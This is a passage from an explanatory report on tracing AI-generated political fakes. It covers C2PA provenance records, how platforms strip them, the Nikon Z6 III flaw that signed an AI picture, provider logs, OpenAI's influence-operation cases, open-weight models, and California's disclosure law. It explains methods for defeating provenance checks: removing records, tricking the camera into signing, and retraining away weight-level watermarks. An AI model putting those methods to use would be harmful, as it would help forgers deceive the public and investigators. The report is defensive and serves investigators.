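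| Levy Armstrong's arrest | None reported | Google could not reproduce the first result and gave no explanation | The White House defended the post; Levy Armstrong's lawyer cited it in court |
| McConnell in hospital | None reported | None reported from OpenAI | None reported |
| "California voter" | None reported | None reported from Google | None reported |

OpenAI or Google could have closed an account without announcing it, as ElevenLabs reportedly did after the Biden robocall. The clearest action by a provider was Google's repair of Gemini, which helped people check fakes but did nothing about the people who made them.

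In the Levy Armstrong case, identifying the generator would have added little to what was known about who was responsible. The White House had posted the picture on its own account, and an official responded to criticism by writing that "the memes will continue". The post was still up the following afternoon, according to IBTimes UK's *The White House Got Caught Photoshopping Tears Onto An Activist's Face* (2026). Confirming a Google watermark would have mattered mainly to Google, which would then have had to decide whether the edit broke its rules.

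The picture did become evidence in court. In early February, Levy Armstrong's lawyer, Jordan Kushner, asked the judge to ease the conditions of her release, arguing that the government had acted in bad faith. His filing cited the altered photo, which made her appear to cry and darkened her face, according to The New Republic's *White House’s AI-Edited Arrest Photo Comes Back to Bite Them in Court*. To make that argument, Kushner needed only the two versions of the photo and the account that had posted the altered one.

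Defense lawyers outside the case disagreed about how much the picture could help the defense. Jeffrey Lichtman told The Intercept that he would use it to argue that the prosecution was political. Ron Kuby did not expect a judge to dismiss the case or impose any meaningful sanction. The prosecution was still going on in November, when Burris reported a new defense filing about what Levy Armstrong had said in the church (*Prosecution of church protesters hits snag over anti-Christian allegations*).

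## Signed provenance records and what platforms do with them

The watermark in the fake McConnell picture identified OpenAI as the provider, but not the model or the date. A signed provenance record can hold the name and version of the tool that made a file and when it was made, and anyone with the right software can read it without asking the provider. But the record is easy to lose because it sits in the file's metadata. In October 2025 a reporter posted an AI video with such a record to eight social platforms, and all eight removed the record, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025).

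### The parts of a record

Six companies, including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, began developing the Content Credentials standard in 2021. C2PA, which now maintains it, has more than 300 members. The current specification is version 2.4, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026).

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) explains how an AI company should fill in a record. Suppose a commercial generator had made the invented picture of a candidate taking an envelope in a car park. Its record would have these parts:

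| Part | What it holds | In the car-park picture |
|---|---|---|
| Actions assertion | What the software did, when, and which software it was | "Created", a time, the generator's name and version, and a code for AI-generated media |
| Hard binding | A hash, which is a short code computed from the file's contents | The code for this exact file |
| Claim | A list of the assertions, with a hash of each | The two entries above |
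| Claim signature | A digital signature on the claim | A signature that only the provider's private key can produce |
| Certificate | The signer's name, confirmed by a certificate authority | The provider's company name |

An assertion is a single statement about the file. The standard defines about 20 kinds, but only the actions assertion and the hard binding are required.

Changing even one pixel of a picture produces a completely different hash, so the parts of the record can be checked against one another. Suppose a forger wants the car-park picture to pass as a camera photo. If they rewrite the AI entry, it no longer matches its hash in the claim. If they correct that hash, the signature no longer fits the claim, and they can't replace the provider's signature without the provider's key. Copying the record from a genuine photo fails too, because its hard binding matches only that photo.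 The forger could sign a new record with their own key, but it would carry their own certificate. The easiest option is to delete the record.

### How a record describes AI content

The first entry in the actions assertion records how the file originated. It is "created" for a new picture, or "opened" for an altered one, in which case the changes follow. AI actions also carry a code from a vocabulary kept by IPTC, a news industry standards body. `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` means that a model made the whole picture, and `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` means that AI changed or added to existing material.

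A SynthID result for an image can't distinguish between those two cases. A record can even include where the change was made. One of C2PA's examples marks a 415-by-390-pixel rectangle where AI removed a tree, and another marks a face that AI replaced between seconds 32.5 and 47 of a video. C2PA recommends recording the changed area, but editing tools can leave it out.

The entry for the tool may identify the company but not the model. Google Cloud, for example, lists more than 20 image, video and music models whose output carries Content Credentials, and gives the tool as "Google Media Processing Services". The standard has a separate AI disclosure entry for the model's name and identifier, but it requires only the type of model, such as "diffusion".

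A record can also include the prompt, the random seed and any reference images. In a smear case, the prompt might be the best evidence of intent. But C2PA warns that prompts can contain personal information and tells toolmakers to get the author's consent before embedding one, and someone planning a smear has good reason to refuse.

### Who vouches for the signer

The certificates are the same type that web browsers use to check a website's identity. A certificate authority confirms who an organisation is and issues a certificate linking its name to its key. C2PA publishes a trust list of the authorities it accepts.

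Checking tools report two grades of success. "Valid" means the record is intact and matches the file, but the signer may not be on the trust list. "Trusted" means the signer is also on the list. The difference matters when a record names a provider because, as Young and colleagues point out, a malicious signer could use a certificate that only appears to belong to a known company. The trust list is meant to catch such certificates.

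C2PA also tests products through a conformance program that opened in June 2025. By May 14, 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, including OpenAI's generator, and others were waiting. Gemini's record checker, which is separate from its SynthID check, supports only records that use version 2.2 or later of the C2PA standard and come from listed products. Google warns that the checker may mark other records as invalid. An investigator who sees that result should try the public site verify.contentauthenticity.org before suspecting tampering.

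Certificates expire, so the standard lets signers add a time stamp from an independent service. The stamp shows that the file and its record existed at a particular time, so a checker can accept an old record if its certificate was valid when the tool signed it.

### What a valid record proves

Young and colleagues describe two guarantees: the listed organisation signed the record, and nobody has changed the record or the content since. If the car-park picture had a trusted record from a provider, that record would show that the provider's system signed this exact file and declared it AI-generated. This would be much stronger evidence of the provider's identity than any forensic match.

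The signing key normally belongs to the company, so the signature doesn't identify the person who typed the prompt. It also doesn't show whether a scene is true. C2PA (2025) limits the check to whether the record is well-formed, free from tampering and signed by someone on a known list. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critical analysis of the standard, also distinguishes provenance, the history of a file, from authenticity, which includes whether the content represents real events truthfully.

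A valid record can also be incomplete. If somebody brightened an unmarked fake in a photo editor that supports the standard, the software would accurately record that a user had opened a picture of unknown origin and brightened it, and would sign that record. A careless reader would see a reputable company's signature and no mention of AI. C2PA writes that a file with gaps in its history "can still be trusted based on the signer", but that is reasonable only for the steps the signer's own software carried out.

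### When a camera signed an AI picture

A signature is only as reliable as the software that decides what to sign. On August 27, 2025, Nikon released firmware that let its Z6III camera sign photographs. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and creators who needed a high level of trustworthiness.

Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found a way to make Nikon's Z6 III sign a picture it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that he took a memory card holding a picture from a camera that could not sign, put it into the Z6 III, and used the multiple-exposure mode, which combines two shots. He chose the existing picture as one shot and took the other with the lens cap on, which added only black. The camera signed the result, and the public verification site accepted it. Horshack later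 converted an AI image of a pug flying a plane into Nikon's raw file format and got the camera to sign that too.

The signature on the pug image was genuine, and nobody had stolen a key. The same trick could have put a camera maker's genuine signature on a fake photo of a politician, which is a more dangerous error than a missing record.

Nikon suspended the service in September and told users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch, so honest photographers also lost the proof attached to their pictures. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes two gaps in the repair. A camera that already held a certificate could keep signing pictures until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud service, and the available verification tools did not check by default whether a certificate had been revoked. When Horshack forced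 that check, the pug picture failed as it should, so he asked the developers of one widely used tool to make the check automatic.

Nikon could not close the second gap itself because it was in other developers' tools. C2PA recommends, but does not require, that signing tools include a certificate's revocation status. If an editor's checking tool doesn't look up that status, it may show no problem with a signed Z6III photo from those weeks, and the editor would need to know the camera's history to doubt the photo.

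### From the generator to the viewer

Usually nobody tampers with the provenance record, but it still rarely reaches the public. The provider signs the car-park picture when its system generates it, so the first download has a complete record.

Suppose the maker then crops the picture in an editing program. A program that supports the standard checks the existing record, stores it as an "ingredient" of the new one, and signs the cropped file with a new hash. A viewer could then see both steps and the company that signed each. A program that doesn't support the standard will either drop the record or leave it in a file it no longer matches. The mismatched record would still show that the provider had signed some file, which gives an investigator a lead but proves nothing about this picture.

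When the maker posts a signed file, every resized or recompressed version the platform makes has different bytes, so the original hash can't match any of them. The platform could sign a new record for each version that refers to the original record, but C2PA says social media platforms commonly remove or corrupt the record instead. A screenshot also loses the record, because it creates a new file.

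Viewers can do more with a provenance record than they could a year ago, if it reaches them. Google Photos shows who signed a file, with the latest signer first. Tarre (2026) reported in *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* that Google extended its support for Content Credentials across Search, Gemini, Chrome, Pixel phones and its cloud service in May 2026. Google Messages followed by September, according to Android Authority's *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (2026). For an investigator, though, the useful copy is the file the first poster uploaded, and possibly only that person or the platform has it.

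### Recovering a lost record

The standard includes a way to find a stripped record again, which C2PA calls a durable Content Credential. It works in three steps:

1. The toolmaker stores a copy of the record in a searchable database. It also either hides an identifier in the picture as a watermark or computes a fingerprint, here meaning a code that describes how the picture looks and changes little when somebody resizes it.
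2. A person who finds a stripped copy sends it to a lookup service, or extracts the code on their own computer and sends only that.
3. The service returns the stored record.

A watermark can point to one specific record. A fingerprint finds near matches, so C2PA recommends that a person compare the results by eye. The hash in the recovered record will not match a recompressed copy, so only the watermark or the resemblance links the copy to the record. The cryptographic guarantee covers only the original file.

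Few investigators can yet count on recovering a provenance record stored outside the file. Storing the records is optional, C2PA runs no central database, and each database operator sets its own privacy rules. In 2025, C2PA members were still discussing how a checker should find the right database. Gemini doesn't read records stored outside the file. OpenAI's SynthID watermark can outlast the record, but a match in OpenAI's checker doesn't recover it.

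### Which generators attach records

*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how platforms label AI content, examined files from popular generators before uploading them and found three kinds of marking.

| Generator | Marking in the file's metadata |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT (images) | Content Credentials |
| Gemini (video) | Content Credentials |
| Grok (images and video) | Content Credentials |
| Adobe Firefly (video) | Content Credentials |
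| Runway Gen-4 (images) | Content Credentials |
| Meta AI (images) | IPTC code for AI-generated media, outside any signed record |
| Kling (images and video), Happy Horse (video) | A separate "AIGC" label |

Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but in March 2026 its generator did not appear to attach signed records. The code in its images is ordinary metadata, which anybody can add, change or delete, so it can support a label but is poor evidence of where a picture came from. The "AIGC" labels produced errors on the public verification site.

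In the same study, Gemini reported a SynthID mark in the ChatGPT and Runway images, although Google's help page says that Gemini can recognize only content from Google's own tools. A SynthID report from Gemini is therefore not enough to attribute an image to Google's tools, and a signed record, if the file still has one, is a better guide.

Coverage also varies within a company. OpenAI attaches signed records to images and PDFs but only a watermark to synthetic audio, so a cloned voice made with its tools would have no signed record. When the Post ran its test in 2025, OpenAI's Sora video generator added Content Credentials in the consumer app but not in the version for developers. OpenAI has since discontinued Sora.

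### What happened to marked files on social platforms

According to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), nine platforms say they look for signed or embedded marks to label AI content: Behance, DeviantArt, Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. X, where the altered arrest photo and the fake McConnell picture spread, is not among them. The company, then called Twitter, belonged to C2PA before Elon Musk bought it.

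A platform can read a file's record and show users a label, and it can separately keep the record in the file so that others can inspect it. The Post tested both with a single Sora video. A reporter confirmed that the file's record mentioned Sora and OpenAI, then posted the video with default settings on eight platforms. None kept the record or let users see it. Only YouTube disclosed anything, and it put the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to open.

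Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, audited labels on a larger scale in October 2025 and March 2026. Both audits covered Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube.

| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One Sora video on eight platforms | All eight removed the record; one disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic |
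| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts of AI images and videos | 169 labelled, or 33%; Pinterest was best, at 55% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 images |

Every platform except Instagram improved between the two audits. These were easy cases, since nobody had tried to remove the marks before posting. All three tests also predate the labelling rules due in California and the EU in the summer of 2026, so the figures may be out of date.

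The generators and the platforms often used different marks, or different versions of the same one. According to IPTC, LinkedIn read Content Credentials but not the plain IPTC code, so it recognized everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Instagram seemed to do the reverse. Pinterest looked for both marks but could not interpret Google's more complex records, so it recognized files from OpenAI and Meta but not Google. LinkedIn and Pinterest each scored 67% because they recognized two of the three generators. IPTC proposes that every generator attach both marks. Indicator found that the upload device also affected whether a label appeared, which generators could not fix.

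Even perfect labelling would help little with tracing. A label such as YouTube's marks media as synthetic, but the platform has removed the record containing the details that would identify the provider. Some platforms may still have those details. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally, without showing users anything. Anyone contacting a platform about a viral fake should therefore request the original upload, whatever provenance data the platform read from it, and the account details.

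## Closed services, open-weight models and how far the trail goes

A platform can find the account that posted a fake. If a closed model made the fake, the model's provider may also be able to find the account that generated it, along with a name and a payment card. OpenAI has traced propaganda to its users' accounts, although most of it was text. When somebody makes a fake with an open-weight model on their own computer, no company has records to search, and the evidence usually identifies only the model family. That was the case for a parody that cloned Kamala Harris's voice in 2024 and for pictures of rioting migrants that a pro-Russian campaign had spread by 2025.

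### What a closed provider can hold

Every request to a closed model goes through the provider's servers, so the provider can store the prompt, any uploaded files, the output and the time. It also has some information about the account. OpenAI's reports on government requests list the user's name, email address, payment information and transaction history as examples of "non-content" data. Prompts, uploaded files and outputs count as content, which has stronger legal protection.

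Login records usually include IP addresses, which identify internet connections. An IP address is weak evidence of a user's location because a virtual private network (VPN) replaces it with an address elsewhere. OpenAI has closed accounts belonging to operators in Russia, China and Iran, all of whom used VPNs.

A watermark containing a user number would let the provider identify the account directly, but OpenAI's marks have none. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), many videos from its Sora generator did show the creator's name in a visible moving mark, which any viewer could read without asking the company.

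### From a file to an account

Without a user number, the provider has to search its past outputs for the suspect file. Some providers may keep only a hash of each output, to save space. An ordinary hash no longer matches once a platform has recompressed the picture, so the provider needs a perceptual hash, which stays nearly the same when the picture changes slightly. This kind of hash can also recover a stripped provenance record. The provider computes the perceptual hash of the suspect picture, looks for stored hashes that differ from it in only a few places, and opens the records linked to the closest matches.

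The size of the collection matters. Suppose each code has 64 bits and the provider accepts a difference of up to eight. If the codes of unrelated pictures agreed only by chance, the probability that two of them matched would be:

*p* = Σ C(64, *k*) / 2⁶⁴, summed over *k* from 0 to 8, or about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

A provider with a billion stored pictures would then expect 0.28 false matches per search, and about one search in four would turn up an innocent user's account. If the provider searched only the 20 million pictures that users made in the week before the fake appeared, the risk would fall to about 1 in 180. Real codes produce more false matches, because pictures with similar layouts get similar codes. The provider should therefore compare the fake with the matched picture by eye, read the prompt, and check that the account made its picture before anybody posted the fake.

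OpenAI had internal image and audio search tools, built on earlier systems for ChatGPT's images, that could trace videos back to Sora "with high accuracy". It gave no accuracy figure and did not explain whether the tools could trace a video to an individual account or only confirm that Sora had made it.

Asking the company's chatbot is no substitute for such a search. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a 2026 test in which researchers at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, had popular AI tools make fake election pictures, audio and video, then asked chatbots whether the results were authentic. Most of the chatbots were wrong, even about images they had made themselves. A chatbot normally has no access to other users' sessions, so it judges a picture without the record of how it was made.

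Tracing one fake from the same tests would require two companies' records. The researchers asked Runway, a commercial generator, for a picture of somebody tampering with mail ballots, and Runway drew the scene with ordinary mail instead. They then uploaded that picture to Gemini, which added the ballots when asked. A watermark check on the finished picture would point to Google. Google's records could show the upload and the request, but the prompt for the original scene would be in Runway's records.

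### How long records last and who can get them

A provider can search only the records it has kept. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes prompts from August and October 2025, which shows that some records survive for months. The company may have copied those prompts when it first investigated the accounts, so they don't show how long it keeps an ordinary user's data.

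A legal demand can delay the deletion of a provider's records. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), an entry from a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause from one regional version of OpenAI's privacy policy that lets the company keep data for as long as a legal duty lasts, for instance after it receives a subpoena. An investigator who serves a subpoena early may therefore save records that would otherwise be deleted before a court resolves a dispute over them.

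Under the policy that OpenAI (2025) publishes for law enforcement, American agencies can obtain non-content data with a subpoena or court order. Prompts and outputs require a search warrant or its equivalent, except in emergencies. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 224 requests for non-content data and disclosed data in response to 146 of them, covering 307 accounts. It received 75 requests for content and disclosed data for 62. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 non-content requests and 146 content requests for the first half of 2026. These totals cover investigations of every kind, so they don't show how many requests concerned election fakes.

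These procedures work best when the investigator already knows the account. An investigator who has only a viral picture needs the company to search all users' content for a match, and it is unclear when a court would order that. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025) discussed the problem after a warrant for ChatGPT data about one specific user became public. It asked whether prosecutors would next seek "reverse prompt warrants", which start from a prompt and demand the accounts that typed it, and whether they would shop around for a judge willing to sign one. It also asked how far back OpenAI could run such a search and whether free and paid accounts differed. Such a search would invade the privacy of people whom nobody suspects, because the company would have to search their conversations too.

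Private parties can also seek the provider's records. The candidate in the invented car-park case could sue the unknown maker and serve a civil subpoena on the provider. OpenAI answers valid civil requests as far as the law permits, but where it legally can, it notifies the user before disclosing anything, which gives the maker a chance to object. With nine days to the election, the answer would probably come too late to affect the vote. A journalist or fact-checker can only ask, and a company may decline to answer, as Google in effect did over the altered arrest photo.

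### What OpenAI has found in its own records

A provider can also start from a suspicious account and search for what its user published elsewhere. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in this or similar ways over two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI writes the case studies itself and chooses which ones to publish. Outsiders can read the social media posts but not the logs that connect them to ChatGPT.

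The February 2026 report shows what a provider can learn from its logs. One user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts, none with a declared connection to Rybar. More than 150,000 people saw one of the tweets and 57 saw another. Nobody outside the company could have known that one prompt produced all six. Even so, OpenAI could not confirm how the text got from the ChatGPT account to the accounts that posted it.

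Users also reveal plans that no published file would contain. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes a Russian operation in Latin America built around a fake research centre. Its operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models for campaign material. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they did ask for fake leaked documents and for scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. A record of a script identifies the account that requested it, but not who or what voiced the recording.

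The operators' boasts also need checking, as OpenAI warned that they had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with. One claim had some outside support. The operators said they had sent Peruvian schools a fake official email asking for events on Ukraine that mentioned a controversial Ukrainian nationalist, and OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press.

OpenAI's evidence usually identifies a country or a type of organisation, rarely a person. It linked the Latin American operation to a group called Politology or La Compania, reportedly a successor to the influence network of the late Russian oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin, but did not attribute the operation to a specific actor. The same October report covers an Iranian operation that placed nearly 100 articles under seven invented journalists' names. OpenAI thought a commercial firm was working for hire but could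 not identify the firm. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI inferred from the vocabulary of one group's prompts that its members probably had links to China's public security system, but could not establish which institution they worked for.

Tracing is also harder when operators use more than one company's tools. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes Russian operators who had ChatGPT write a video script, split it into two-sentence pieces and write a video prompt for each piece. They then apparently gave the prompts to another company's generator. OpenAI could trace the script but could not confirm which service had made the videos, or the AI newsreader in some of them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that the company has encountered this increasingly often.

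| Case and date of report | What OpenAI traced to its own tools | What came from elsewhere or stayed untraced |
|---|---|---|
| Stop News, October 2025 | Text, video scripts and a few images posted on X | The newsreader and other videos |
| Rybar, February 2026 | Social media posts, and Sora videos promoting the brand | Some posts by the same accounts |
| Chinese "cyber special operations", February 2026 | Edited status reports, text only | Memes and cartoons of Japan's prime minister |
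| Two Chinese groups, June 2026 | Comments, comic strips, cartoons of Donald Trump and edited pictures | False posts about a ChatGPT data leak |
| International Burke Institute, August 2026 | Posts, logos for a dozen Telegram channels and a profile picture | The articles on its website |
| Latin American research centre, October 2026 | Internal reports, fake documents and audio scripts | Much of the centre's published research |
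| Invented journalists, October 2026 | Edited articles, emails to editors and comments, text only | None reported |

No entry concerns a cloned voice, and the pictures in the June and August reports were cartoons, edited illustrations and logos. The reports show that a provider can connect published material to an account, but not how often this would work for a photorealistic fake of a politician that has been through several platforms.

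Outsiders have confirmed some of what OpenAI reported and corrected other parts. X appears to have suspended one set of accounts in the June case without prompting from OpenAI. After OpenAI's original 2024 report on Stop News, the French agency VIGINUM and other researchers found that the operation's apparent partnerships with British websites were probably fictional, and OpenAI lowered its rating of the operation's reach. OpenAI also has a stake in some of what it reports, since the June report accuses a Chinese network of trying to damage its reputation.

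After a provider closes an account, the operation behind it can continue where the provider can't see it. Stop News came back after OpenAI banned it in 2024. In October 2025, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. Weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead. OpenAI found matching memes online and concluded that its models had not made them. The user's reports also mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese open-weight models that the operators ran on their own machines, but OpenAI did not establish which model, if any, had made the memes.

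### Models that anyone can download

Whoever runs an open-weight model decides what to log and what marks to add. If they run it on a home computer, the prompt and the picture stay there until the user deletes them. The software that comes with the model may add any watermark as a separate step, which the user can switch off.

Some people use open-weight models without running them. A hosting company may run the model on its servers and sell access, and a photo app may send its users' requests to that host. Only the app's operator can then identify the user, because the host knows only the app. In principle, investigators can trace the media to a user's account, as they can with a closed provider. But a forensic match identifies only the model, so unless the host or app adds its own mark, investigators still have many companies to ask.

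Fine-tuning makes the model family harder to identify, though an unusual fine-tune could be a better lead than the original model. Suppose the car-park picture came from a small add-on trained on photographs of the candidate and shared on a model-hosting site, where 40 people had downloaded it. If the site kept download records, those would give a manageable list of suspects, while a popular base model might have a million downloads. Forensic tools can seldom identify a specific add-on, so the investigator would more likely find it by searching hosting sites for the candidate's name.

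### Watermarks built into the weights

Researchers have tried to build the watermark into the model so that the user has no separate watermarking step to switch off. In *The Stable Signature* (2023), Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues retrained the decoder of an image generator so that every picture it produced contained a chosen string of bits. The detector still recognised more than 90% of pictures cropped to a tenth of their original area, with a false-positive rate below one in a million.

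A mark like this survives damage to the picture far better than changes to the model. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Signature is Unstable*, retrained the marked decoder until its pictures no longer contained the bits, and image quality stayed about the same. Retraining may not even be necessary where several models share a decoder design, because users can replace the marked decoder with an older, unmarked copy.

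The publisher could give each business customer a decoder with its own string, which would identify the customer whose copy made a picture. A public download gives everybody the same file, so there the mark could identify only the model. It could still help with the many users who never remove it. Someone planning a smear has more reason to remove it, and once one person publishes a cleaned copy of the model, others can use it.

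### The Harris parody and TorToise

On July 26, 2024, Elon Musk reposted a video on X that looked like a Kamala Harris presidential campaign ad. A cloned voice made Harris appear to mock her own candidacy. Pindrop, which had traced the Biden robocall six months earlier, filtered out the background music and scored the audio in four-second segments. It found 15 synthetic segments and six that were not, because the video also used clips of Harris's real remarks.

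Pindrop then compared the synthetic speech with its collection of more than 350 generators and named TorToise, an open-source text-to-speech system. TorToise is available on GitHub and Hugging Face, which host software and models, and as part of other voice-cloning packages. Pindrop's product chief, Rahul Sood, said that a commercial vendor could be reusing TorToise or that a user could have run the open version (Biometric Update, *Pindrop introduces voice deepfake detection tool, tracks down Harris spoof source*). The evidence could not show which of these had happened.

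Pindrop used the same kind of analysis in the Biden case. There it identified ElevenLabs, a business that had customers' payment details and reportedly suspended one of those customers. With TorToise, by contrast, there was no central operator who could look up the user. If a vendor had reused the system, it might have had an account on file, but Pindrop could not identify the vendor.

The video's creator could be identified without the account, because the video came from a commentator's own channel, Mr Reagan, and he said publicly that he had used AI to generate Harris's voice. His statement confirmed that the voice was synthetic but not that TorToise had made it, so the attribution to TorToise has weaker support than the one to ElevenLabs. Sood argued that the incident showed the limits of watermarking, since many open-source systems don't use it. Pindrop sells an alternative to watermarking,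 but the point holds for any tool that adds no watermark.

### Operation Overload and Flux

Operation Overload is a pro-Russian campaign that impersonates news organisations. Researchers at Reset Tech, a London nonprofit, and Check First, a Finnish software company, counted 587 separate items from the campaign between September 2024 and May 2025, most of them made with AI tools. They had counted 230 in the year to June 2024. Gilbert's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports that the researchers struggled to identify the tools but narrowed the source of some pictures down to one tool. Those pictures purported to show Muslim migrants rioting and setting fires in Berlin and Paris.

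The main evidence came from SightEngine, a commercial image-analysis tool, which rated several of the images 99% likely to have been made by Flux. Like Pindrop's 99% for the robocall, this figure is not a false attribution rate. It also doesn't show how the tool treats models related to Flux, such as HiDream.

The researchers also wrote prompts for Flux, including phrases such as "angry Muslim men", and got pictures that closely resembled the campaign's. This shows that Flux could have made the originals. The resemblance would be stronger evidence if the same prompts had given clearly different results in other generators, but Gilbert mentions no such comparison.

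Black Forest Labs, the German company that develops Flux, offers some versions as a service and releases the weights of others. In its reply to Gilbert, the company listed safeguards, including "provenance metadata that enables platforms to identify AI generated content", and said that preventing misuse depended on developers, platforms and authorities working together. In the part Gilbert quotes, it neither confirmed nor denied that Flux had made the pictures, and it did not mention searching its records or acting against any account.

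The researchers found no metadata in the images. The operators may have run a downloaded copy of the model and added none, or they may have used the company's service and posted the images on a platform that removed the metadata. Only in the second case would the company have had an account to close. An original file from the operators, or a search of the company's past outputs, might have shown which happened.

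The campaign also cloned voices, but the researchers did not name a generator for them. A video posted on X in February 2025 appeared to show Isabelle Bourdon, a French academic, urging Germans to riot and vote for the far-right AfD. The footage came from a university video about a prize she had won.

TikTok and Bluesky acted against accounts that spread the material, which they could do without knowing which generator had made it. TikTok removed 13 accounts whose videos had three million views, and Bluesky suspended 65% of the fake accounts. According to the researchers, X had done very little despite repeated reports.

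### Who could still act

In both cases, anyone trying to assign responsibility has to look beyond a single provider to several companies, each with different powers and knowledge.

The publisher of the weights makes the decisions that nobody can reverse later. It chooses the training data, tests the model and decides whether to release it, and it benefits when the model becomes popular, so there is good reason to judge it on its choices before release. Black Forest Labs took one such step in March 2025, when it joined the Internet Watch Foundation, a child protection charity, and got access to its safety tools (IWF, 2025). Political fakes are harder to screen out in advance, since a picture of a riot or of a named politician can be satire, illustration or fraud depending on its caption.

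There is a strong case against holding the publisher of an open-weight model responsible for each fake, because the publisher never sees the prompts, can't recall the copies, and can't stop others from retraining the model. Making it pay for every misuse might lead careful companies to stop releasing open models while anonymous publishers continued. Some laws already treat open-source developers differently for related reasons.

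Sites that host models can remove a file and suspend the person who uploaded it. This is most useful against an add-on built to imitate one candidate, because the add-on's name makes its purpose plain. Removal works poorly against a general model such as TorToise, because most of the model's uses are harmless and anyone who has already downloaded it keeps a copy. Checking every upload would also be difficult on a site with hundreds of thousands of variants.

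An app or hosting company that runs an open-weight model for its customers is in nearly the same position as a closed provider. It can keep records, add a mark, refuse requests and close accounts, and it earns money from each use. It has a weak excuse for doing none of these things if it only argues that somebody else trained the model. A small app could object that it can't afford forensic search tools, but that is a less persuasive reason not to keep basic account records. The practical difficulty is identifying the right company, so a host's own watermark or signature would help an investigator more than another mark from the model's publisher.

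A cloud company that rents out computers has its customers' names and payment details and can cut off those who break its rules. But it generally doesn't see what its customers run, and requiring it to look would expose the work of many businesses that have nothing to do with fakes. It makes more sense to expect the company to respond to specific, well-supported complaints. Many image and voice models can also run on an ordinary gaming computer, with no cloud company involved.

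The table compares how far an investigator can get with evidence about the generator in each arrangement. Evidence about who posted the fake is separate and may lead further.

| How somebody ran the model | Who has records of use | Highest level from the file alone | Highest level with the operator's records | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model on the provider's service | The provider | Provider, from a watermark or signed record | Account, and a person if the account details are genuine | The Biden robocall, made with ElevenLabs |
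| Open-weight model on a host or in an app | The host, the app or both | Model family, or the host if it adds its own mark | Account, once the investigator has found the right company | Operation Overload's pictures, if its operators used a Flux service |
| Open-weight model on the user's own computer | Only the user | Model family | Person, if police obtain the computer and its files | The Harris parody, if its maker ran TorToise himself |

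## What the law asks of providers

Providers decided for themselves whether to mark their output until China began requiring marks in September 2025, and California and the EU followed in August 2026. The required marks can lead an investigator to a company but seldom to the user, because neither California nor the EU makes providers record which user made a file. To hold the company liable, a plaintiff would still have to show that it broke a duty and so caused the harm. In the United States, a 1996 law on internet services might block the claim even then.

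### California's hidden disclosure

The California Legislature has amended its *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) twice. The original text set a start date of January 1, 2026. A 2025 amendment moved the date to August 2, 2026, and added duties for platforms and model-hosting sites. A second amendment, SB 1000, took effect on September 30, 2026, the day it became law.

In August the act covered only services with more than a million monthly visitors or users, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains. SB 1000 dropped that threshold, so anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California now has the same duties under the act, whether it is OpenAI or a two-person company that builds a face-swapping model.

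Those duties start with a hidden disclosure in every image, video or audio clip that the system creates or alters. CalMatters' *SB 1000* (2026), a page from the news site's bill tracker, gives the current wording. The disclosure must convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created the content or altered it. If a covered service had made the car-park picture in October 2026, an investigator who recovered the disclosure would learn which model made it, when, and whether the service drew the whole scene or changed an existing photo.

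The disclosure must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", but only as far as technically feasible. Signed records are easily lost and watermarks have room for little more than a number, so no single technique meets the requirements. However, the act lets a provider convey the details through a link to a permanent web page, so a watermark could carry the number and the page could hold the details.

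Providers don't have to mark minor modifications, such as cropping, resizing, or changes to brightness, contrast or color. This exemption lowers the risk that a picture someone only brightened in ChatGPT will look like an OpenAI fake, but it can also exempt misleading edits. According to Levy Armstrong's lawyer, the White House's altered arrest photo darkened her face as well as adding tears. California would require a mark for the tears but not for the darkening alone.

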